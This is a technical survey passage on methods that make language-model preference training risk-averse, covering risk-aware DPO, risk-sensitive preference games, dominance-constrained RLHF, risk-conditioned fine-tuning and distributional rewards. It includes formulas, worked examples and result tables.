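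That calculation works only if how much raters agree reflects severity. Raters might all prefer a sentence without a spelling mistake but mostly fail to notice a dose that is ten times too high, so the spelling mistake would look severe and the dosing error trivial. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that clinical answers can win comparisons because they are clear or confident, even when they are less accurate or less safe.

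More comparisons cannot solve this problem in general. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only choices between responses can always select the best available model. In its example, one of the prompts is a critical medical question, but this can't be inferred from the number of wins. The theorem covers both DPO and RLHF. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) studies the same question with unlimited, error-free comparisons, which separates the limits of comparison data from the effects of noise and small samples.

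A further problem is that the reward's zero point is unknown for each prompt, and different zero points put different prompts in the worst 5% of all conversations. The zero point doesn't change which policy has the best CVaR on a single prompt.

An explicit reward or cost model has the same problem if developers fit it only to comparisons. Labels for individual responses, such as the three severity levels in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, can help. But someone must still assign a number to each level, which means deciding how many minor harms are as bad as one severe harm.

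### Risk-aware DPO

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a risk measure to DPO without training a reward model. They treat each token as a separate action. At every point in a response, the policy maximises

average risk-aware advantage of the next token − beta × KL(policy, reference model).

The advantage measures how much better a token is than the usual continuation when the reference model generates the rest of the response. A nested risk measure adjusts the value of what follows at each step, whereas a static one applies only to the final total.

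Nested risk measures are more cautious than static ones. Suppose each of ten tokens independently has a 5% chance of adding a cost of 1. The static measure averages the total cost over the worst 5% of responses, which gives about 2.3. The nested measure averages over the worst 5% of outcomes at every token and gives 10, although all ten tokens would add a cost in only about one in 10 trillion responses. According to Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, nested measures are easier to compute step by step but harder to interpret.

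As in DPO, the unknown reward drops out of the derivation. The resulting loss for a pair is

−log σ(implicit reward gap − beta × (drift along loser − drift along winner)).

The drift along a response is the sum, over its tokens, of

risk measure of log(π_ref(z) / π(z)),

where z is a possible next token drawn from the reference model. If the risk measure is the plain average, this is an earlier method called token-level DPO. A second version gives the drift terms an adjustable weight and uses only the loser's drift to change the policy. It therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference model along rejected responses.

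The risk measure covers the reference model's random choice of next token but not uncertainty about the reward, since the loss doesn't depend on how many comparisons support a preference. Zhang and colleagues say that they address risk from the training process, and they list conflicting human preferences as a different source of risk.

Drift is also a poor measure of harm. The table uses the paper's formula for CVaR and the worst 5% of next tokens.

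| Change to a dangerous token's probability | Average drift | CVaR of drift |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 0.05% | 0.18 | 4.61 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The risk score is large when the policy nearly eliminates the dangerous token, but barely increases when the policy makes it a hundred times as common. This is because the formula is based on tokens that the reference model tends to use, so the score mostly reflects tokens that the policy has stopped using.

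Zhang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews with GPT-2 Large and on Anthropic's dialogue data with two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. It ranked responses about as accurately as token-level DPO or better, and stayed closer to the reference model. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the second version of their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO and 53.0% for the better version of token-level DPO. These results show better control of drift, but the experiments did not measure severe harm.

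### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, modify IPO to account for risk. They treat training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to give the answer that people would prefer. Ordinary IPO maximises the average probability of winning. Their version gives more weight to the opponent's responses that a policy is least likely to beat.

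Let S(y) be the risk-adjusted probability that response y beats the opponent's responses. For two responses y and y′, the loss is

(log(π(y) / π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) − (S(y) − S(y′)) / beta)².

Suppose response a beats every opposing response 60% of the time, while response b beats nine-tenths of them 70% of the time and the remaining tenth only 5% of the time. The two objectives favour different responses when beta is 1 and the reference model gives a and b equal probability.

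| | S(a) | S(b) | Share of a, compared with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all opposing responses | 0.60 | 0.635 | 49% |
| Average over the hardest tenth | 0.60 | 0.05 | 63% |

The method uses a preference model instead of a reward model, to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another. The main version assumes that this model is correct, so its risk adjustment doesn't account for uncertainty about what people want. The researchers prove that the learned policy approaches the ideal risk-adjusted one as the amount of data grows, if the KL penalty is strong enough. For CVaR, which averages the worst fraction f of outcomes, the bound on the remaining error grows with 1/f², so focusing on the worst 5% could require up to 400 times as many comparisons as using the average of all outcomes.

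Measuring risk over the opponent's responses also doesn't account for a policy's own rare disasters. In the two-policy example, policy A always gives the same response, so none of its responses are harder to beat than others. Policy B's risk-adjusted score against A is still 95%, because the method averages over B's own responses. The severity of a disaster also has little effect on the score, since a response can do no worse than lose every comparison.

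The framework also allows a risk measure over groups of raters or over prompts. A measure over groups of raters would address rater disagreement by penalising a response that one group strongly rejects. A measure over prompts changes which prompts training concentrates on, but not the ideal policy for any single prompt.

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF and policies built on a Llama 2 model. A response won only if an AI judge preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer than the opponent's. The table shows the win rate, averaged over eight opponents, on the worst 12.5% of prompts. Entropic risk is an alternative to CVaR that gives exponentially more weight to worse results.

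| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with helpfulness | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPO | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| IPO with CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| IPO with CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| IPO with entropic risk, setting 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |

Entropic risk with this setting improved the worst results in every group without significantly reducing the overall preference win rate. Both CVaR versions did slightly worse than ordinary IPO on the two groups of harmful prompts. Each group had 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% contains only 12 or 13. The reported standard deviations range from about 5 to 12 percentage points.

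These results show that a direct method can make a policy more consistent across prompts, but they don't measure how much harm its worst responses do. This is because a response counts as safer whether it is harmless or only slightly less dangerous than the opponent's.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a constraint based on first-order stochastic dominance. A policy dominates the reference model in safety if its costs are no higher at any quantile, from the mildest response to the worst.

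Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to

weighted average over quantiles of max(0, reference cost − policy cost) ≥ κ.

The developer chooses κ and the weights. Equal weights apply to all quantiles alike, while CVaR weights apply only to the worst ones. During training, RAD samples responses, scores them with a cost model and gives each response a bonus for every quantile threshold its cost is below.

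The constraint is weaker than its name suggests because it counts improvements and ignores quantiles where the policy is worse. If A is the reference model, policy B improves on it by 1 at 95% of quantiles, so B satisfies the equal-weight constraint for any κ up to 0.95, despite its rare disasters. B scores zero and fails if CVaR weights are placed on the worst 5%, but if they are placed on the worst 10%, it scores 0.5 and could pass, even though its CVaR is 10 and A's is 1.

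Chittepu and colleagues prove that CVaR falls by at least κ minus the weighted amount by which the policy is worse. They report that this weighted amount usually approaches zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce that.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the BeaverTails dataset, with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. The table shows the share of test responses that the cost model judged safe. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each model's responses on HarmBench to be less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful, or more harmful.

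| Method | Safe responses | Win, tie and loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55% | 12%, 20%, 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% |

Putting more weight on the worst quantiles improved safety, while equal weights brought no clear gain over Safe RLHF. With CVaR weights, the policy had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF but a somewhat higher average cost, and its answers scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. With exponential weights, helpfulness was about the same as with Safe RLHF.

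Developers can estimate such a distribution because the cost model scores each new response. However, Chittepu and colleagues fit that model to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so a cost of 20 reflects how consistently raters judged a response more harmful than others, and may not measure how much damage it would do. They used the same cost model for the training signal and the safety rates, so HarmBench is the more independent test.

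### One policy with an adjustable risk level

A chatbot for casual conversation may need less caution than one for medical advice. Earlier risk-averse RLHF methods trained a separate policy for each fraction of worst outcomes they targeted. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one policy that takes this fraction as an input, so users can change it without retraining.

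For each prompt, training randomly picks the size of the worst fraction to focus on and samples several responses. A reward or cost model scores them, and a small network predicts the conditional value at risk (CVaR) threshold, the score that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Training then gives extra weight to responses that score below the threshold. The policy adapts to the chosen fraction by mixing five small sets of parameters, which add about 1% to the size of the smallest model tested.

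The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table shows safety scores on data from Safe RLHF, averaged over the worst responses to each prompt. Higher scores mean lower predicted harm.

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate policy trained for the tested fraction | 8.58 | 9.21 |
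| Single adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable policy almost matched the separate ones at fractions it had not trained on. Prompting an untrained model to be cautious gave a score of only 0.98 on the worst 20%. A different AI judge slightly preferred the separate policies for safety, with win rates between 52.5% and 56.4%.

The objective accounts for rare bad responses to each prompt but averages over prompts. If every response to a few prompts is dangerous, safe responses to other prompts can offset them. RAD pools prompts and responses, so such prompts would appear in the worst part of its distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward and cost models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

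### Distributional rewards in control

In control tasks, the same action can lead to different results by chance. Xu and colleagues developed uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning (UA-PbRL), which combines this randomness with uncertainty about the reward.

The method starts with a prior that acts like extra wins and losses against an average trajectory. With one extra win and one extra loss, a trajectory that wins seven of ten comparisons with average trajectories gets a reward of log(8/4) = 0.69 instead of log(7/3) = 0.85. A trajectory that wins 700 of 1,000 still gets about 0.85. In the full method, a neural network learns how many extra wins and losses to use.

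A second network then predicts a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. The policy learns a distribution of future total rewards and uses that distribution's CVaR to choose actions. A wide distribution can come from a random environment or from uncertain rewards, and the policy avoids both without distinguishing them.

It is less clear whether the learned variance measures epistemic uncertainty. Xu and colleagues prove that, if a best reward estimate exists, repeated updates lead to the same estimate from any starting point. Their loss is the squared difference between this estimate and a reward drawn from the network's distribution. If the updates ran to completion, the loss would be lowest when the variance was zero. The remaining variance may therefore depend on when the updates stop and on other training details.

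The experiments added random disturbances to some regions of three mazes and two robot navigation tasks. The researchers generated labels from the true rewards and the number of steps in those regions. The table shows the average reward over the worst 10 of 100 test runs.

| Task | CPL | Ordinary reward model | Five reward models, risk-averse policy | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | −30.3 | −60.0 | −60.0 | −16.6 |
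| Maze 2 | −15.7 | 42.3 | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| Maze 3 | −1.5 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 48.9 |
| Ant robot | −2,803 | −3,092 | −2,592 | −2,215 |
| Swimmer robot | −3,981 | −4,513 | −3,792 | −3,498 |

UA-PbRL had the best worst-case results on every task, though the maze results varied widely between the four training runs. Avoiding risk sometimes lowered its average reward, which was −2,913 on the swimmer task, compared with −2,498 for CPL.

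CPL had better worst-case results than the ordinary reward model on three of the five tasks, so a separate reward model did not by itself reduce risk. The CVaR objective helped. Replacing it with an average while keeping the distributional reward lowered the ant robot's worst-case result from −2,215 to −2,635. Replacing the learned prior with a uniform one gave −2,577.

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues study a related approach that estimates rewards from comparisons while the system interacts with its environment. They prove that its average shortfall from the best risk-averse policy shrinks towards zero as the system gains experience. The proof assumes that the reward for a whole trajectory lies between 0 and 1, so no reward gap exceeds 1 and labels remain informative about the gap's size. It therefore doesn't cover a disaster with a gap of 19.

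### What a direct method would need

The methods minimise different risks, so a lower risk score in one doesn't imply a lower score in another.

| Method | Randomness covered by the risk measure | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware DPO | Next tokens drawn from the reference model | None |
| Risk-sensitive preference games | The opponent's responses | Preference model for pairs |
| RAD | Costs across prompts and responses | Reward and cost models |
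| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Responses to each prompt | Reward or cost model |
| UA-PbRL | The environment and the estimated reward | Reward model that predicts a distribution |

Direct methods have reduced drift from the reference model and made win rates more consistent on difficult prompts. Methods such as SafeDPO, which use safety labels, have also made harmful responses less frequent. The methods that minimised the average severity of a policy's own worst outcomes all used a separate score. Xu and colleagues leave incorporating uncertainty into direct methods for future work.

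This score could come from people labelling the severity of each recorded response, rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons. Developers could then include the severity scores in DPO by adjusting the reference model's probabilities, as CoDPO does for length. In the earlier example, multiplying the disaster's severity score by 20 before the adjustment would give the same ideal policy as minimising CVaR over the worst 5%.

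Recorded responses may not include the policy's worst ones. If a policy gives a disastrous response once in 10,000 times, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that samples low-reward responses more often, so that training includes more rare failures. This method needs a reward to find those failures, and training directly on preferences would need a person, a program or another model to provide the same information.
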